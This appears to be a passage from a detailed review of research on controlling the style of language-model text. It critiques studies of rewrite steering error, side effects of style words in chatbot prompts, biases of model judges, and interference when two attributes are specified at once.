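There is also a more basic objection to scoring formality by counting word classes. The linguist Scott Jarvis argues that lexical diversity depends on how people interpret both the form and the meaning of words. *Formality in mediated and non-mediated discourse* (2022) applies this argument to formality and concludes that an automatic measure should start from a definition informed by human judgement. The ranking of Dutch texts from speech to newspapers fits most people's intuitions about formality, but it compares whole genres. It doesn't show whether the formula also tracks what readers notice when a model rewrites a single text, and the check with Llama3.1-8B involved no human readers.

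The objection carries less weight for the link between formality and reading difficulty. Nearly all readers would agree that "The aforementioned incident transpired" is both more formal and harder to read than "well this happened", so the link probably doesn't come from the formulas alone. The scores for variety of vocabulary are more doubtful. If the judge was right every time it disagreed with the formula, the formula got the direction of the change wrong in about a third of the rewrites, and some of the steering error measured for vocabulary would be measurement error.

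## What happens when a model is optimised against the measure

Chang and colleagues also tried to reduce the steering error of Llama3.1-8B. They reworded the prompts, generated many rewrites and kept the best, and trained the model to minimise the error directly. Training reduced the error most, but nearly all of the improvement came from making changes closer to the requested size, and side effects remained.

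### Rewording the prompt

The researchers gave the model the main test's 2,048 requests in several wordings. The plainest wording only named the attributes to change. Others added a list of concrete tips, or asked the model to propose edits before making them. One, meant as a worst case, gave only phrases such as "make it higher-quality" as direction. They tried most wordings with and without the clause that told the model not to change anything else.

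With the plain wording and the clause, median miscalibration was 0.667. Adding the tips and dropping the clause cut it to 0.444, about the same as the much larger Llama3.1-70B achieved with the plain wording and the clause (0.455). But orthogonality stayed close to 1 for many requests whatever the wording, and the clause was one of the few things that lowered it. The clause therefore seems to make the model edit less overall, which reduces drift but also reduces the change the user wanted.

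The tips came from the model's own proposals for edits, and some could cause side effects. In one example, the user wants a text to be longer, more formal and less varied in vocabulary, but doesn't mention reading difficulty, the only other attribute. The first tip is to combine short sentences into longer ones. In a text made up of 12-word sentences, merging them in pairs would raise the reading level by 0.39 × 12, or 4.7 grades. It would barely change the formality score, which depends only on word classes.

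### Picking the best of many rewrites

If no prompt produces a clean rewrite, the model may be unable to write one, or it may do so only rarely. *Best-of-N sampling* helps distinguish these cases. The model rewrites the same text N times with some randomness, and a program scores each version with the formulas and selects the one with the lowest steering error. The researchers used values of N from 4 to 128.

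With only four attempts, Llama3.1-8B reached a median steering error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429. Its median orthogonality was 0.673, compared with 0.718 for Llama3.3-70B, which had been the best of the sixteen models.

This doesn't show that the small model interprets requests better, because the other models had only one attempt each, and the program that picked the small model's best attempt had the exact position of the goal, which no prompt contained. Picking the best of several attempts lowers the error even if they differ only by chance. Vafa and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave people five attempts to reproduce a target image with an image generator. Rewording a person's first prompt the same number of times, without using the target, produced more than half of the improvement that people achieved.

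The best rewrites found by sampling came from the model, so it can produce them. Vafa and colleagues divide a user's shortfall into two gaps. The producibility gap is the distance between the ideal output and the best output the model can produce. The steerability gap is the distance between that best output and the one the user gets. The error of the best sampled rewrite is an upper bound on the producibility gap. If a single attempt usually has a much larger error than that bound, the difference must be part of the steerability gap.

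Good rewrites are rare, however. The best of four random attempts is typically in the top sixth of everything the model would write for that request, and the best of 128 is typically in the top half a percent. Doubling the number of attempts never lowered the median error by more than 0.031, so after the five doublings from 4 to 128 it was still at least 0.249. If that error were spread evenly over the four attributes, the rewrite would miss its targets by 1.3 grades of reading difficulty and 178 words.

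All 2,048 winners at N = 128 passed the check for unrelated rewrites, so the program did not select texts that fit the four formulas but had nothing to do with the source, although in theory it could have. It is unknown whether the winners were also well written.

The method takes up to eight GPU-hours for N = 128, compared with half an hour for a single attempt at each request. It also needs a goal with numerical coordinates, which a request like "more formal" does not provide.

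### Training on the steering error

Reinforcement learning can make a single attempt more likely to produce one of the rare good rewrites. Chang and colleagues limited this experiment to reading difficulty and formality, and each training request changed only one of them. The main test had no requests of this kind. Orthogonality is easier to interpret here, because the only direction perpendicular to the request is the other attribute. All of the perpendicular error is therefore a side effect, meaning an unrequested change in that attribute.

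For each request, the model wrote 64 rewrites. The reward for a rewrite was its steering error with a minus sign, so a smaller error meant a higher reward. The training program then compared each reward with the average of its group:

advantage = 64/63 × (reward − average reward of the 64 rewrites)

If the average error is 0.30, for example, a rewrite with an error of 0.10 has an advantage of 0.203, and one with an error of 0.50 has an advantage of −0.203. The program kept the eight best and eight worst rewrites and adjusted the model to make the best ones more likely and the worst ones less likely. An extra term tied the size of this shift to the difference in reward, and another penalised large departures from the model's original behaviour.

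The training set had 3,072 requests based on 384 source texts. The researchers tested the model on 1,024 requests based on 64 other texts. For comparison, they trained one version with only miscalibration as the penalty and another with only orthogonality. The table shows the means for each version, which are not comparable with the medians from the four-attribute test.

| Version of Llama3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
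|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Base model, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error cut that error by 60%, well below the error of the base model's best of 128 attempts. Miscalibration fell from 0.986 to 0.294, but orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160.

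In the paper's text, the trained model's orthogonality is 0.121, but in the table it is 0.160, and 0.121 belongs to the best of 128. The table is probably right, because Chang and colleagues write in the same sentence of the text that the trained model lags behind the base model on orthogonality, which is true of 0.160 but not of 0.121. They did not correct the mismatch in the published conference version.

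The version trained on orthogonality alone has a nearly perfect orthogonality of 0.025 but the worst steering error in the table. Its miscalibration of 1.463 is worse than a model would get by returning every text unchanged, so some rewrites must have changed the target attribute in the wrong direction or by more than twice the requested amount. The training did not discourage either mistake because it rewarded only the absence of side effects.

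Training on miscalibration alone had the opposite problem. Orthogonality rose to 0.366 because nothing penalised drift in the other attribute. The average steering error was 0.210, the same as for the best of 128, but orthogonality was three times as high. An evaluator who looked only at steering error would have rated the two methods equal.

The version trained only on miscalibration did worse on miscalibration (0.542) than the version trained on the full error (0.294). Chang and colleagues suggest that a reward that ignores one attribute treats all levels of that attribute as equally good, which could make overfitting worse. The scale of the reward may also matter. If training used the same ratio as the evaluation, requests for small changes would have had an outsized influence, because a miss of the same size counts for more on them. The researchers report only one result for each reward,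 so some of the gap could also be chance variation between training runs.

These results come from one small model and two attributes. The researchers think larger models might gain more from such training, but adding attributes could create new difficulties. A main training run took six GPU-days, which many research groups could manage. MLD3's code includes the training scripts, but the developers have not documented them and warn that they are not well tested.

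### Copying the source text

The base model's orthogonality is low partly because the model sometimes copied the source text. It did so word for word in 135 of the 1,024 test cases (13.2%), and a copy counts as having no side effects. Without the copies, its average orthogonality rises from 0.147 to 0.147 / 0.868 = 0.169. The trained model never copied and scored 0.160. Among texts that each model rewrote, side effects were therefore about equally common before and after training, and perhaps slightly less common after. This comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because it also rewrote the texts that the base model copied, which may have been harder.

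The wording of the requests may have encouraged copying. In both sample rewrites the researchers print, the instruction includes the clause against changing anything else. Returning the text unchanged satisfies this clause but ignores the rest of the request.

Training on the full steering error discourages copying, while training on orthogonality alone rewards it. Anyone who reports orthogonality should therefore also report how many outputs were copies, or at least how far the texts moved.

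Even when the base model did not copy the source, it changed little. The average BLEU score between source and rewrite, where 1 means identical, was 0.864 for the base model, 0.761 for the best of 128 and 0.529 for the trained model. Chang and colleagues see this fall as a good sign because it means the trained model edits more freely. Style-transfer researchers would have counted it as a loss of content. Rephrasing a fact and deleting it both lower BLEU, so the score doesn't show which happened.

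### Did training separate the two attributes?

Chang and colleagues also tested the models on requests to change both attributes at once, which the trained model had not been trained on. They again compared correlated requests, such as making text more formal and harder to read, with anti-correlated ones.

| Mean orthogonality | Base model | Base model, best of 128 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
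| Correlated requests | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.322 |
| Anti-correlated requests | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.005 |

The gap almost disappeared after training, which the researchers take as a sign that the model had become better at controlling each attribute independently. However, it closed mainly because the correlated requests got worse by 0.106, while the anti-correlated requests improved by only 0.013. The paper does not give the number of requests in each group, but with about 500 in each, a difference of 0.013 could easily be chance. A user who wanted a text to be more formal and easier to read would have got little improvement on this measure, while one who wanted it more formal and harder to read would have got a less balanced result than before.

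Copying complicates this comparison too. Suppose the base model also copied 13.2% of the texts for these requests, equally often for both kinds. Without the copies, its orthogonality would be 0.249 on correlated requests and 0.380 on anti-correlated ones. Training would then have worsened orthogonality by 0.073 on correlated requests and improved it by 0.063 on anti-correlated ones, which are closer in size than the uncorrected changes. But nobody has published the copying rate for these requests, so this is only a guess at how much copying might matter.

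There is also a more favourable explanation for the decline on correlated requests. A tendency to raise formality and difficulty together helps when a user wants both, so breaking that tendency in training would hurt performance on these requests. The training also rewarded the model for changing one attribute while holding the other still. If the model does this even when a user asks for both to change, its orthogonality will be high because it has left out one of the requested changes.

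So the link between the two attributes may have weakened, but this doesn't mean the model can set each one independently. That would require orthogonality to fall on the anti-correlated requests without rising on the correlated ones.

In the movement diagrams for single-attribute requests, many source texts did not move before training. After training they moved consistently, but the diagrams still show some side effects, especially drift in reading difficulty when the request was to change formality.

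### Two rewrites from the trained model

The two sample rewrites show which edits the model learned to make, but neither is typical. The researchers chose the talent-show article because, of the texts the base model had copied, the trained model changed it most, as measured by BLEU. They chose the party post because it showed the largest reduction in perpendicular error.

The trained model had to make the talent-show article much more informal, and its version begins "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now". Adverbs rose from 4.3% of words to 14.2%, and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%. The formality formula subtracts both and halves the total, so these two changes lowered the score by 8.6 points, half of the 17.3-point fall. Adding "like" and "totally" is an easy way to lower the score, even though the formula doesn't measure slang itself.

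The same filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which added 3.9 grades of reading difficulty. Slightly shorter words took off 1.2 grades, so the article rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6. Splitting the text into sentences of about 26 words would have cancelled this increase without affecting formality, because the formality formula doesn't count full stops.

A reader probably would not find this version nearly three grades harder, since its words are simple and its long sentences are loose strings of short remarks. They might find it irritating instead. The paper's example of a bad answer, the rambling sentence about cats, has much the same style. Training on the formulas pushed the model towards this style because neither formula penalises it directly.

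The party post had to become more formal and easier to read. The model used longer words, averaging 1.4 syllables instead of 1.1, which added about 3.5 grades to the reading level, but it offset this by shortening the sentences, which took off 3.9. The reading level ended at grade 5.8, just below the original 6.0.

The trained model raised formality by 0.435 on the test's scale, which fits "more formal", whereas the base model had overshot. The request also asked for "easier to read", which requires a change of at least 0.2, here to grade 4.0 or below. The trained model avoided the side effect but did almost nothing to make the text easier to read. The paper lists steering errors of 0.623 for the base model's rewrite and 0.366 for the trained model's. The base model's error is too low to match the scores printed beside it, because its reading difficulty alone was at least 0.88 above the goal.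 Sorting the scores into bins might explain the difference.

The trained model also kept a detail missing from the base model's excerpt. It rewrote the writer's "girl i like" as "The individual I have a romantic interest in", which is stiff but accurate. Keeping this detail does not raise the score under either formula.

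## Style words in a chatbot's instructions

People who build chatbots usually put an adjective such as "friendly" or "concise" in the model's instructions, without defining it, rather than specify a word count or a reading grade. Cho and colleagues measured how twelve such words affect qualities that the instructions don't mention. They found many side effects and concluded that repairing one often weakens the style the developer asked for, but their results show this clearly for only two of the five pairs they tried to repair.

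### Twelve words and 12,200 answers

To find out which style words developers use, the researchers searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, for papers on chatbots published between January 2023 and June 2025. The 127 papers they surveyed describe 342 chatbots and contain 462 different style words, three quarters of which occur only once. The researchers kept the 16 words that occurred at least five times and merged those with similar meanings, such as "short" and "concise". This left 12 words: concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, friendly, detailed, engaging, curious, polite, impartial, outgoing and efficient. Of the chatbots, 52% had only one style word in their instructions, so testing one word at a time matches common practice, at least among researchers.

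The experiment used the opening messages of 200 conversations. Half came from people using chatbots for tasks ("write python function to reverse a sentence") and half from everyday dialogue ("Excuse me. Is this seat taken?"). GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B answered each message five times for every style word, with an instruction that named the topic and ended, for example, "Please be concise in your response." The models also answered each message once without a style word, for a neutral comparison.

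That makes 200 × (12 × 5 + 1) = 12,200 answers, the size the researchers give for their released dataset, CASSE (Conversational Agent Stylistic Side Effects). The figure is presumably per model, since three models would have produced three times as many.

Qwen3-8B then served as the judge, comparing each styled answer with the neutral answer to the same message. For each of the twelve styles, it picked the answer that showed more of that style, such as the more concise or more expert one. The two answers appeared in random order, and the judge could not choose a tie.

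### How to read the table of win rates

The result is a 12 by 12 table, averaged over the three models and both kinds of conversation. Each row is a word in the instructions, and each column is a style the judge looked for. For example, the "concise" row shows how that word affected all twelve styles, and the "expert" column shows which words made answers seem more or less expert. The diagonal shows whether each word produced its own style, and the other 132 cells show possible side effects. An extra column gives the share of styled answers that were longer than the neutral one.

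In the table, the word "expert" made answers seem more efficient (a win rate of 66.0%), but "efficient" made them seem less expert. The paper reports the second win rate as 37.8% in one place and 34.6% in another, both well below 50%. A single correlation between expertise and efficiency would hide this asymmetry.

"Concise" had some of the clearest side effects. Its win rate was 25.6% for expertise and 23.2% for helpfulness, so the judge preferred the neutral answer about three times out of four on each. "Efficient" had smaller side effects, with win rates of the disputed 37.8% for expertise and 33.8% for helpfulness.

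Answers written with "detailed", "outgoing" or "expert" were usually longer than the neutral answer in more than 70% of comparisons. With "concise" or "efficient", they were longer in fewer than 21%. Since these two words shortened answers about equally often, Cho and colleagues see the difference between their side effects as a sign that similar words can work differently. But the length column doesn't show how much shorter the answers became, so length could still explain the difference if, for example, "concise" removed a hundred words and "efficient" removed twenty.

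Side effects also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. GPT-5-mini changed little in task conversations, while Qwen3-8B showed strong side effects in both task and everyday conversations. With Llama 3, "impartial" generally raised the other styles in task conversations and lowered most of them in everyday ones. A developer therefore can't assume that "concise" will lower a particular chatbot's perceived expertise by the average amount.

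### Repairing five side effects

The researchers next chose five of these side effects to repair. On Llama 3, "concise" made answers less expert, "efficient" made them less helpful and "curious" made them less empathetic. On Qwen3-8B, "engaging" made answers less impartial and "polite" made them less efficient. The researchers studied the "curious" and "engaging" pairs only in everyday conversations.

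They tried two ways to restore the lost style. The first named both styles in the instruction. The second kept the original word and added a direction for the lost style to the model's activations. Each cell in the table gives the win rate of the requested style, then that of the lost style, both against neutral answers.

| Requested / lost style | Requested word only | Lost style's word only | Both words | Requested word plus steering |
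|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise / expert (Llama 3) | 81.2% / 28.1% | 47.9% / 70.9% | 48.2% / 70.9% | 36.7% / 66.0% |
| Efficient / helpful (Llama 3) | 53.2% / 29.1% | 58.7% / 59.9% | 39.4% / 94.5% | 31.5% / 94.1% |
| Curious / empathetic (Llama 3) | 82.2% / 43.8% | 73.0% / 83.8% | 93.4% / 87.8% | 94.0% / 82.0% |
| Engaging / impartial (Qwen3-8B) | 98.2% / 30.4% | 24.8% / 78.8% | 99.0% / 48.4% | 94.8% / 47.4% |
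| Polite / efficient (Qwen3-8B) | 69.7% / 44.0% | 22.1% / 52.2% | 98.3% / 64.1% | 95.9% / 45.9% |

Asking Llama 3 to be both concise and expert raised expertise from 28.1% to 70.9%, but lowered concision from 81.2% to 48.2%. These scores are almost identical to those for "expert" alone. Cho and colleagues suggest that expertise needs a minimum length, which conflicts with being concise. Llama 3 may instead have failed to follow one of the two instructions. Sampling many answers, as Chang and colleagues did with rewrites, and checking whether any are both short and expert would help to tell these explanations apart.

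Asking for "curious" and "empathetic" raised both styles. Curiosity went from 82.2% to 93.4% and empathy from 43.8% to 87.8%.

Even by itself, the word "efficient" had little of its intended effect. Answers written with it seemed more efficient than neutral ones in 53.2% of comparisons on Llama 3 and 52.2% on Qwen3-8B, barely above chance. On Llama 3, "helpful" made answers seem more efficient more often (58.7%) than "efficient" did. The intended effect was therefore already small before efficiency fell to 39.4% in the combined instruction.

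### How general is the trade-off?

According to the paper's abstract, repairs "often degrade the primary intended style". When the instruction contained both words, the requested style weakened in two of the five pairs and held steady or became stronger in the other three. Steering weakened the requested style in three pairs, but for "engaging" the drop was only from 98.2% to 94.8%.

In both clear cases, Llama 3 had to combine a word that shortens answers with a style that tends to suffer when answers are short. This is decent evidence that brevity is hard to combine with expertise or helpfulness in that model, but much weaker evidence for a general conflict between styles. The researchers chose the pairs because their side effects were strong, and each pair was tested on only one model, so a difference between two pairs may be a difference between Llama 3 and Qwen3-8B.

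Some of the gains are also suspiciously large. Llama 3 reached 94.5% for helpfulness when asked to be efficient and helpful, but only 59.9% when asked just to be helpful. Qwen3-8B reached 98.3% for politeness when asked to be polite and efficient, compared with 69.7% when asked just to be polite and 22.1% when asked just to be efficient. Cho and colleagues suggest that an efficient chatbot may come across as more polite.

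A difference between the prompts may be a simpler explanation. In the appendix, the prompts for both repair methods begin "You are a helpful assistant", but the printed prompts for the original answers do not. If the researchers used these prompts as printed, the repair prompts differed from the neutral ones by more than the style words. That would explain why two different methods produced nearly the same jumps, to 94.5% and 94.1% for helpfulness and to 98.3% and 95.9% for politeness. Rerunning the neutral and single-word prompts with the same opening would show whether the opening caused the jumps.

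The paper is also inconsistent about how it joined the two words. The main text has "and", while the appendix has "but", which sounds more like a warning that the styles conflict. The side effects persisted when the researchers reversed the order of the words, so they don't seem to depend on which word comes last.

### Prompting against activation steering

Naming both styles worked better than steering in nine of the ten comparisons in the table. The exception was curiosity, where steering was ahead by 0.6 percentage points. Steering barely helped the "polite" pair, raising efficiency only from 44.0% to 45.9%.

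The steering was fairly basic, however. The researchers compared three layers and, according to their algorithm, used the one that most increased the lost style, without checking the effect on the requested style. They then built the direction into the model at a fixed strength. A lower strength might have preserved more of the concision.

The method used to find the style direction may also have been a problem. Each prompt offered a styled answer as option A and a neutral answer as option B, and the direction was the difference between the model's activations when the chosen letter was A and when it was B. Because the styled answer was always option A, the direction also includes any difference between the letters themselves, which is unrelated to style.

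It is unclear whether the prompt given to the steered models included the requested style word. The main text and one appendix include it, but another appendix describes a prompt without it. If the prompt didn't include the word "concise", a low score for concision would hardly count as damage. The results fit the main text better, at least for Qwen3-8B. Its answers scored 95.9% for politeness when steered towards efficiency, which is hard to explain if the prompt didn't ask for politeness.

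The researchers set aside a fifth of their data for testing, which would give 200 comparisons for the "polite" pair. They report that the steered efficiency score of 45.9% is significantly below 50%, but a score that close to 50% would need about 600 comparisons to be significant. They may have included conversations already used to build the steering directions, or generated more answers than they describe. Reusing conversations would, if anything, have favoured steering, but steering still did worse.

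### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate doesn't measure the size of a difference. The 25.6% for expertise could mean that concise answers seemed slightly less expert in most pairs, or that they seemed much less expert in about half the pairs and the judge chose at random in the rest. Random choices in half the pairs would add about 25 percentage points to the win rate.

The judge must often have guessed on the everyday messages. Few replies to "Is this seat taken?" show any expertise, but the judge still had to pick the more expert one. When it detects no difference, it may also choose by something else, such as length or general polish. The judge's printed prompt contains the two answers but not the user's message, which makes helpfulness especially hard to assess, although the paper's pseudocode lists the message as an input.

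The judge, Qwen3-8B, is also one of the tested models. A preference for its own writing would not favour either answer in a pair, because the same model wrote both. But Qwen3-8B may be better at recognising its own version of "expert" than GPT-5-mini's, which could partly explain why Qwen3-8B's side effects looked stronger.

Other judges would probably have given similar verdicts on many styles. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes. Even when two judges disagreed about which answer was better overall, they agreed on which had more of a given attribute 85.9% of the time. But this figure excludes two small judges that often favoured an answer because of its position, and comparisons in which a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Cho and colleagues' judge had to decide such doubtful cases too. Judges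 could also agree because they share a bias.

### Is the entanglement in the chatbot or in the judge?

The table of win rates can't show whether a low win rate for expertise arises because the chatbot wrote a less expert answer or because the judge confuses expertise with something else. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, made 18 types of edit to texts, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality, and found that language models confused different criteria when scoring the edited texts. The same kind of test would show whether Qwen3-8B rates an answer as less expert when an edit changes only its tone.

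People also let a good or bad impression of one trait affect their scores for others, which is called the *halo effect*. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring as the correlation left between trait scores after adjusting for real differences between essays. On one set of essays, the median was 0.19 for the language models and 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. Replacing the model judge with people would therefore not necessarily reduce the halo effect in the table's scores.

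Length is the most likely source of confusion. *APM* (2026) analysed which attributes of chatbot answers vary together, and the largest group centred on verbosity. Verbose answers tended to use sophisticated vocabulary, and terse ones simple language. Cho and colleagues found similar length groups. The link between length and vocabulary isn't necessarily a judging error, since a longer answer has more room to show knowledge.

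Cho and colleagues acknowledge the correlation with length but argue that it does not hold for every style. Answers written with "impartial" had a win rate of 57.7% for impartiality, although they were longer than the neutral answer in only 42.6% of comparisons. This effect is small, so it supports their argument only weakly. The results for "expert" are better evidence. Those answers were usually longer in more than 70% of comparisons, so a judge that only counted words would have rated them more concise less than 30% of the time, whereas Qwen3-8B did so 42.5% of the time.

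A judge can have a more subtle preference for elaboration, though. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same content, one of them dressed up with authoritative-sounding phrases. It preferred the elaborated answer every time, but it penalised obvious padding. They write the probability that a judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* as

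P(a preferred) = σ(θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ)

where θ is the quality of an answer, x is 1 if the answer is elaborated and 0 if it is not, c is the judge's liking for elaboration and κ is its preference for the answer shown first. The function σ turns the total into a probability. If we add 0.5 to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtract 0.5 from c, every probability stays the same. More comparisons of the same kind therefore can't show how much of a verdict is due to quality and how much to elaboration.

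The same algebra applies if θ stands for expertise, so making CASSE larger would not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues propose presenting the same content at two levels of elaboration. For CASSE, a researcher could add words but no information to the concise answers, then ask the judge again which answer is more expert. If the 25.6% rose to nearly 50%, the lost expertise would be mostly due to presentation. A developer might still care if users react as the judge does.

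The strength of this preference in Qwen3-8B is uncertain and would need to be tested directly, because findings on judge models vary. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a very small verbosity bias in all 21 judges it tested on one set of chatbot answers, but notes that other tasks could give different results. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judge models preferred longer answers even when the extra text was filler, one preferred shorter answers, and one was close to neutral.

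Even a perfect judge could not decide which of these changes are unwanted side effects. Cho and colleagues chose pairs based on statistically significant falls in the win rates. A significant fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but that doesn't mean anyone would object to it. A developer who asks for an engaging chatbot may not mind if it becomes less impartial about films, but would probably mind if it became less impartial when advising people on how to vote.

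## Controlling one attribute while a second is also specified

Unwanted changes are easier to identify when the user sets a level for both attributes, for example by asking for an email that is slightly funny and moderately persuasive. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues tested whether language models can still control one attribute when the request also specifies another (*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, 2026). Control usually got worse, though by very different amounts. The model that was best with one attribute was usually worse than another model with two.

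### Five levels and three conditions

The models had three tasks, each with 75 prompts: arguing for a claim, continuing a story, and describing a few items of data, such as a player's name and team. The instruction named an attribute and a level from 0 (absent) to 4 (as much as possible), and the model wrote one text for each level.

The researchers paired humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness because they expected the attributes in each pair to be independent. By contrast, the anti-correlated requests in the goal-space test go against a known association between attributes.

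The researchers tested each attribute under three conditions. In the first, the instruction mentioned only the target attribute, such as humour. In the second, the instruction also set persuasiveness to the same level for all five texts, and they repeated this for each level. In the third, each text had its own randomly chosen level of persuasiveness.

The main models were Llama 3.2-11B, Google's Gemma 3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. GPT-4.1 judged which of two texts had more of the target attribute. It compared all ten pairs from each set of five texts, seeing each pair in both orders. A text earned a full point if the judge chose it both times, and half a point if the choice changed with the order. The researchers first tried asking a judge to rank all five texts at once, but the order of the texts affected the rankings too much. When ranking texts by humour, one judge model put the text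 it saw first in last place 66.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

### A worked example

The points give an order for the five texts, and Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares it with the requested order. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For five texts without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 20

Suppose the judge ranks the texts in the requested order of humour, except that it places the level-3 text below the level-2 text. Those two texts are each one rank out of place, so the squared rank differences sum to 1² + 1² = 2 and ρ is 0.9. If the judge instead swaps only the level-0 and level-4 texts, the sum is 4² + 4² = 32 and ρ is −0.6.

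A model's score is the average of ρ over the 75 prompts, so a drop of 0.1 in the score is roughly equivalent to one more swap between neighbouring levels per prompt.

### Interference and drift

If ρ falls when the request adds a second attribute, that is a sign of interference, a loss of some control over the target. Interference and drift can each occur without the other. If a user asks only for humour and the stories also become less persuasive at each level, the model has drifted, but ρ for humour can still be 1. If the user asks for both and the stories have exactly the requested persuasiveness but are in the wrong order for humour, there is interference without drift.

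In one printed example of interference, Llama-11B was asked to describe a player called Sundiata Gaines with no humour and a persuasiveness of 3, but it compared his team spirit to "the peach cobbler at the local diner". The model had written the same sentence for the maximum humour level when humour was the only attribute in the request.

The measure misses other changes. The data for this prompt links Gaines only to a team called Georgia, but all four versions written for humour alone, at levels 1 to 4, also call him a "Georgia native". The judge only had to decide which text was funnier, so this unsupported claim did not affect the score.

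### Results for humour and persuasiveness

Each cell in the table gives the score for the attribute alone, then with the other attribute fixed, then with the other attribute random.

| Task and target | Llama-11B | Gemma-12B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, humour | 0.76 / 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.95 / 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Arguments, persuasiveness | 0.81 / 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.98 / 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.96 / 0.84 / 0.81 |
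| Stories, humour | 0.81 / 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.92 / 0.90 / 0.88 |
| Stories, persuasiveness | 0.80 / 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.83 |
| Data, humour | 0.73 / 0.31 / 0.17 | 0.94 / 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Data, persuasiveness | 0.89 / 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.99 / 0.90 / 0.83 |

Every score fell when the request included the second attribute. Averaged over the six attributes and three tasks, scores fell from the first condition to the third by 0.30 for Llama, 0.23 for Gemma and 0.10 for Qwen. The paper's claim that performance often "drops sharply" therefore fits Llama and Gemma better than Qwen.

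Much of the loss occurred even when the second attribute was fixed. Gemma's score for humour in stories fell by 0.14 when persuasiveness was fixed, and by another 0.07 when it varied. Even asking for no persuasiveness could lower the score. Llama's score for humour in stories was 0.81 when only humour was specified, but 0.24 when persuasiveness was also set to 0.

Comparing fixed and random levels also helps to check whether the judge confused the two attributes. If GPT-4.1 rated persuasive stories as less funny, random levels of persuasiveness would distort its humour ranking even if Gemma had followed the request perfectly. A fixed level should cause much less distortion, so this confusion is probably not the main reason for Gemma's loss on humour in stories. It could matter more for persuasiveness in the data task, where Gemma lost 0.08 with humour fixed and another 0.12 when humour varied.

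Gemma-4B, a smaller model, seems to have followed one instruction at the expense of the other. In the data task, its persuasiveness score hardly changed when a random level of humour was also specified (0.95 to 0.94), but its humour score fell from 0.86 to 0.28 when a random level of persuasiveness was. It also lost much more control over humour than over persuasiveness in arguments and stories. Similarly, in the style-word experiment, Llama 3's answers became expert but no longer concise when it was told to be both.

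### Does Qwen really overtake Gemma?

In stories, Gemma scores higher than Qwen on humour alone (0.95 versus 0.92) but lower when persuasiveness varies at random (0.74 versus 0.88). A developer who tested only one attribute at a time would therefore choose the model that performs worse when both are specified.

The scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt. With random persuasiveness, the standard deviation across the 75 stories is 0.25 for Gemma and 0.15 for Qwen. The averages are steadier. If we treat the two models' scores as independent samples, Qwen's lead of 0.14 is about four times its standard error, while Gemma's lead of 0.03 on humour alone is only about twice its standard error.

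Gemma's loss of control over humour in stories is highly significant (p is about 0.00000001), while Qwen's is barely significant (p = 0.043). But the paper's significance tests compare each model only with itself, so they do not show whether the two models differ.

The tests also use a transformed score, z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which stretches the scale near 1. An order with one pair of neighbours swapped has a z of 1.47, but a perfect order would have an infinite z, so the score must have been capped. The published averages and spreads suggest a cap of about 8.4, so the tests depend heavily on how often the order was perfect. On this scale, Qwen's lead with random persuasiveness is about three standard errors. Gemma's lead on humour alone is 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

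The results across all attributes and tasks are more convincing than the result for humour in stories alone. When the request named only one attribute, Gemma was ahead of Qwen in 13 of the 18 combinations of attribute and task, and tied in one. With a random second attribute, Qwen was ahead in 16 and tied in two. The combinations share models and prompts, so they are not independent tests, but such a consistent shift is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen's advantage with two attributes therefore looks firm, while Gemma's advantage with one is small and less certain.

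### Why the clarity scores are so low

Some models had little control over clarity even when it was the only attribute in the request. The table gives the score for clarity alone, then with random politeness.

| Task | Llama-11B | Gemma-12B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.52 / 0.12 | 0.65 / 0.63 |
| Stories | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.92 / 0.29 | 0.89 / 0.64 |
| Data | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.15 / −0.19 | 0.64 / 0.38 |

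If the judge ordered the five texts at random, the scores would average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Llama's scores for clarity in arguments average −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.52, close to what random ordering would give. Specifying politeness as well hardly changed this average, but only because Llama had no control over clarity to begin with.

Low scores could mean that the models did not vary clarity or that GPT-4.1 could not recognise the differences. With the same judge, Gemma scored 0.92 and Qwen 0.89 for clarity in stories, so GPT-4.1 can rank clarity in at least some texts. Perhaps models trained to write clearly do not produce an unclear argument on request, which would leave the judge with five equally clear texts. The data task often allows even less variation, because a clear sentence about a player's team is hard to make clearer.

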